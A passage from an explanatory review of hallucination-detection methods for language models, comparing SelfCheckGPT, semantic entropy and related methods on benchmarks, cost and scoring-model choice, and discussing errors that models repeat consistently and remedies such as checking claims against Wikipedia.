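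The short-answer tests covered five question sets, with ten samples per question. The tests on longer texts covered 7,407 claims about people and other subjects with Wikipedia entries, drawn from two datasets, FActScore and PopQA. The figures are AUROC scores; those for short answers are averages over the five question sets.

| Model and test | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | SeSE |
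|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, short answers | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B, short answers | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, FActScore claims | 0.61 | 0.78 (discrete) | – | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, PopQA claims | 0.62 | 0.79 (discrete) | – | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, FActScore claims | 0.62 | 0.83 (discrete) | – | 0.86 |
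| Gemini 3 Flash, PopQA claims | 0.65 | 0.85 (discrete) | – | 0.86 |

On short answers, SelfCheckGPT equals or beats semantic entropy on all four models. Most of the difference comes from one set of maths problems, SVAMP, where SelfCheckGPT scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.55 on the smaller Llama model. Without SVAMP, SelfCheckGPT averages 0.74 across all the models and semantic entropy 0.73. Ou and colleagues also found the two methods close on trivia and SelfCheckGPT often ahead in maths.

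Semantic entropy did much worse here on the smaller Llama model than on any model in the Nature experiments, although the question sets were nearly the same. Differences in the models or in the implementation could explain the gap. The gap is also a reason for caution about any baseline run by the developers of a competing method, even when they have tried to be fair.

SelfCheckGPT did far worse on longer texts, although it was made to check them. Discrete semantic entropy scored 0.17 to 0.21 higher. Even asking the model afterwards how confident it was in a claim did better than SelfCheckGPT in all four tests, scoring 0.64 to 0.68.

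The size of the gap is hard to explain. Semantic entropy may benefit from using questions aimed at a single claim, which avoids samples that never mention it. But SeSE has no such advantage. It first checks which sampled texts entail each claim, and SelfCheckGPT's Prompt variant, applied to single claims, would average almost the same judgments. Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to judge entailment for both SeSE and SelfCheckGPT. A difference of about 0.2 from the later arithmetic alone would be surprising, so their version of SelfCheckGPT may have differed from Prompt in some other way.

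## Cost, the choice of scoring model and errors the model repeats

### The price of a check

Cost is one reason to replace the Prompt variant with something simpler. Checking an eight-sentence passage against 20 samples takes 20 extra generations and 8 × 20 = 160 Yes/No judgements. The 1,908 sentences in the 2023 experiment required 38,160 judgements. Manakul and colleagues put the cost of these at about $200 with GPT-3 as the scoring model, or $20 with ChatGPT. This is 84 or 8 cents per biography, excluding the cost of generating the samples.

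Most of the money goes on processing the same samples repeatedly, once for each sentence checked. At the time, $200 bought ten million GPT-3 tokens, or about 260 per judgement. Most of those were the sample itself, since the passages averaged 185 tokens. Generating all 4,760 samples would have cost only about $18 at the same price. Doubling the length of a passage makes judging it cost about four times as much, because there are twice as many sentences to check and each sample is also twice as long.

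The simplest way to cut the cost is to draw fewer samples, because each extra one adds less than the one before. With ChatGPT as the scoring model, going from 20 samples to four cut the cost to a fifth and lowered the Spearman rank correlation between passage scores and human labels from 78.30 to 76.41. NLI reached only 73.78 with all 20 samples, but it can run on the user's own computer, and Manakul and colleagues thought it might be the most practical variant for that reason.

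Switching to NLI doesn't reduce the computation needed to draw each sample. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Decoding Memories*. They noticed that answers to the same question often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". With Llama 2 7B Chat, more than 70% of pairs of answers shared an opening. Their program stores the model's calculations for each answer and reuses them for as long as a new answer matches the beginning of a stored one. This doesn't change the probability of each answer. Two further steps do change it, by making the wording less random where the model is already confident or the words seem to matter little.

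On two models and four sets of 400 questions, the program drew the samples 1.9 to 2.8 times faster. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC, multiplied by 100, changed by between −5.0 and +3.3 points and rose by 0.3 on average, so there is no sign of a general loss. The program needs the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used through a closed API, but the company running the model could use it. It should also save less time on biographies, because it can't reuse anything after the first word where two answers differ.

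In the same experiment, before any speedup, semantic entropy's AUROC was 9.7 to 21.5 points higher than SelfCheckGPT's in all eight combinations of model and question set. Ou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues had found that the two methods performed similarly on short answers, so the gap may depend on how Gao and colleagues implemented SelfCheckGPT.

### Which model does the scoring

Prompt's verdicts also depend on the scoring model. In the four-sample test, Manakul and colleagues put the same 7,632 questions to GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the two agreed on 6,227 of them, or 81.6%. Two models answering at random, with the same shares of Yes and No, would have agreed on about 50%. One model was stricter, answering No where the other answered Yes in 1,038 cases, while the reverse happened in 367. Its average score was therefore about 0.09 higher, so a cutoff that suits one scoring model may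 be wrong for another.

Averaging over sentences and samples hides much of this disagreement. The passage scores had a Pearson correlation of 76.47 with the human labels when ChatGPT was the scoring model, and 73.11 when GPT-3 was. GPT-3 had written the passages, so a model can check its own text this way, though ChatGPT did slightly better here. Weaker models of the time, including LLaMA and a smaller version of GPT-3, could not do the task.

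Small models have since nearly matched ChatGPT at scoring. The journal version of *SelfCheck-Eval*, published in June 2026, includes a "contextual consistency module" with practically the same question and scoring as SelfCheckGPT's Prompt variant, so its results show the effect of changing the scoring model. On the 2023 biographies, Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download and run, reached a passage correlation of 76.54, close to ChatGPT's 78.32, and was better than ChatGPT at finding factual sentences. The cost of scoring is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2023.

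The choice of scoring model matters far more in mathematics. For the AIME dataset, GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each of 998 competition problems. One solution, picked at random, served as the main response and the others as samples. Of the main responses, 137 were accurate, 38 had the right final answer but small mistakes in the reasoning, and 823 were wrong. This error rate is specific to GPT-4o and does not apply to current models. The table gives AUC-PR multiplied by 100. Because solutions with small mistakes count as non-factual, random guessing would score 86.3 for finding non-factual solutions and 13.7 for finding factual ones.

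| Variant and scoring model | Biographies, non-factual | Biographies, factual | AIME, non-factual | AIME, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 | 86.3 | 13.7 |
| Unigram | 85.63 | 58.47 | 85.69 | 14.91 |
| NLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 92.50 | 66.08 | 87.64 | 17.45 |
| Prompt, Mistral 7B | 91.31 | 62.76 | 92.15 | 45.31 |
| Prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.85 | 70.73 | 94.79 | 37.75 |
| Prompt, GPT-3.5 | 93.42 | 67.09 | 95.66 | 56.95 |
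| Prompt, GPT-4o | 94.00 | 74.11 | 93.93 | 24.26 |

The unigram variant was no better than guessing on AIME. This is unsurprising, because it flags rare words, and a wrong solution can use the same words and symbols as a right one.

GPT-4o was the best of the four Prompt models at finding factual sentences in biographies but the worst at finding factual solutions on AIME. Averaged over the cutoffs, about one in four of the solutions it would have passed as correct were correct, compared with more than half for GPT-3.5. The test included 137 accurate solutions, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o had written the solutions and was therefore comparing its own work. Another is that GPT-3.5 had helped to label the data by matching final answers. Human annotators checked the labels, but any mistakes they missed could have raised GPT-3.5's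 score. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Asking the scoring model to reason before answering raised GPT-4o's figure to 30.58 but lowered those of Mistral and Llama. Anyone who wants to use Prompt on a new kind of text would have to test scoring models on that text first.

*SelfCheck-Eval* concludes more broadly that all the methods can detect wrong solutions but fail to recognise right ones. Random guessing would show the same pattern, because most of the solutions are wrong. On factual detection, GPT-3.5 scored 50% of the way from chance to perfect on AIME, and 55% on the biographies. Its correlation with the human labels fell much further, from 78.32 on the biographies to 30.08 on AIME, but the first figure is for whole passages, where averaging about eight sentences removes much of the noise, and the second is for single solutions. The Prompt variant with a suitable scoring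 model therefore lost less in the move to mathematics than the correlations suggest.

### Errors that appear in every sample

A better scoring model can only judge more accurately whether the samples agree. Suppose that a sample supports a claim with probability p. If the scoring model makes no mistakes, then

Expected score of the claim = 1 − p

The formula has no term for whether the claim is true. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, that answer has an expected score of 0.05, and so does a correct answer that the model gives equally often. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because both scores just get closer to 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for semantic entropy.

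How common these repeated errors are depends on the model and the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 language models the same multiple-choice questions in many versions, with changes that should not matter, such as a different order of the options. They counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen versions led to the same choice at least 80% of the time. Most errors were consistent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, far more of the errors changed with the prompt, as random guesses would.

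Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but web pages mention Parks far more often. When asked about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease, the same model repeatedly chose tetracycline, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. The version without instruction tuning made the same mistake on the original prompt but chose other options when their order changed, so repeated questioning could expose its mistake but not the instruction-tuned model's.

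Accuracy figures do not show how often a model changes its answer when the prompt changes. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both answered about 35% of the Med-HALT questions correctly, but changes to the prompt altered the first model's answer to 61% of the questions and the second's to only 31%.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether four detection scores separate right answers from wrong ones, or only consistent answers from inconsistent ones. They averaged the scores within each group for each of the 16 models and checked whether the groups differed reliably. Across four detectors and three question sets, scores differed significantly (p < 0.05) between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in six of 12. On TruthfulQA, where consistent errors dominate, no detector reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

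The study concludes that detectors track consistency and not correctness. Its six positive results make that claim too strong, but detectors do seem to track consistency more reliably than correctness. The study is also only indirect evidence about SelfCheckGPT. One of its detectors, SelfCheck, was inspired by SelfCheckGPT but draws no samples. It prompts the model to judge whether the chosen answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes". SelfCheck's results were mixed, and on one question set, Wiki-FACTOR, it separated correct from incorrect answers (p = 0.001) more clearly than consistent from inconsistent ones (p = 0.058).

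### Confident errors in instruction-tuned models

The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot may make repeated errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061.

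For one Llama model with a copy released after each stage of training, the count of confident errors rose from 63 before tuning to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on human preferences, and 852 after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. Confident errors still made up only about 5% to 16% of all the tuned models' wrong answers. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so these shares may not hold for the strongest current models.

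Huang and colleagues also tested how well repeated sampling exposes such errors. They took 1,000 confident errors and sampled ten new answers to each question. At temperature 0.7, 68.4% of the errors persisted in Mistral 7B Instruct and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. At temperature 1, the setting in the SelfCheckGPT experiment, the figures fell to 44.1% and 49.5%.

The higher temperature made the correct answers less stable too. When the team used agreement among the ten answers to separate confident errors from confident correct answers, the results were barely better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen at temperature 0.7, and 0.548 and 0.525 at temperature 1. The models' token probabilities, which SelfCheckGPT was designed to do without, did better, with 0.661 and 0.723, even though every answer in the test had an average probability of at least 0.95.

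The team made this test deliberately hard by selecting answers about which the models were nearly certain, so agreement had little room to vary. They also tested a majority vote over short answers, not SelfCheckGPT itself. One table gives the vote a near-perfect area under the precision-recall curve (0.981 and 1.000), which is impossible with an AUROC close to 0.5. The low AUROC is to be expected for answers chosen in this way, but it doesn't show how well agreement detects the much larger number of errors that models make with less confidence.

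### What the remedies cost

Zhang and colleagues made two additions in SAC3: rephrased questions and answers from a second model. Rephrasing takes fewer resources, but a model can repeat some mistakes when the question is reworded. Ganesh and colleagues used a program to paraphrase each Wiki-FACTOR prompt in ten ways, and the models still made many consistent errors.

A second model helps only if it doesn't share the first model's mistake. Suppose the first model gives a wrong answer 95% of the time, the second gives the same answer 20% of the time, and each supplies half the samples. The expected score rises from 0.05 to (0.05 + 0.80)/2 = 0.425. If the second model also gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, the score stays at 0.05. A second model can also add false alarms, because a right answer would score 0.425 too if the first model gave it 95% of the time and the second only 20%.

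The most direct remedy for errors the model repeats is to check its claims against outside text. Manakul and colleagues tested this in 2023 by replacing the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The figures are Pearson correlations with the human labels for whole passages, multiplied by 100.

| Variant | 20 samples | Wikipedia paragraph |
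|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 58.18 | 58.71 |
| Question answering | 61.07 | 57.26 |
| Unigram | 64.71 | 28.67 |
| NLI | 74.14 | 78.84 |
| Prompt | 78.32 | 85.90 |

The Prompt variant gained the most. Its AUC-PR rose from 53.19 to 65.26 in the harder test for major inaccuracies. The unigram variant became much less accurate because a single paragraph has too few words for its frequency counts. The two best variants improved when they had a reliable text to compare with, while the others gained little or lost accuracy.

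Where a suitable text exists, this check also takes less computation, because it needs one judgement per sentence instead of 20 and no samples. The main difficulty is finding the text. The people in the 2023 test all had Wikipedia articles, and the researchers already knew which article belonged to which passage. A general-purpose checker would have to search for its evidence, and the search can go wrong. When Ganesh and colleagues had models search before answering, more answers became consistently correct. However, some errors that had been consistent now varied with the wording of the prompt, because different wordings retrieved different documents.
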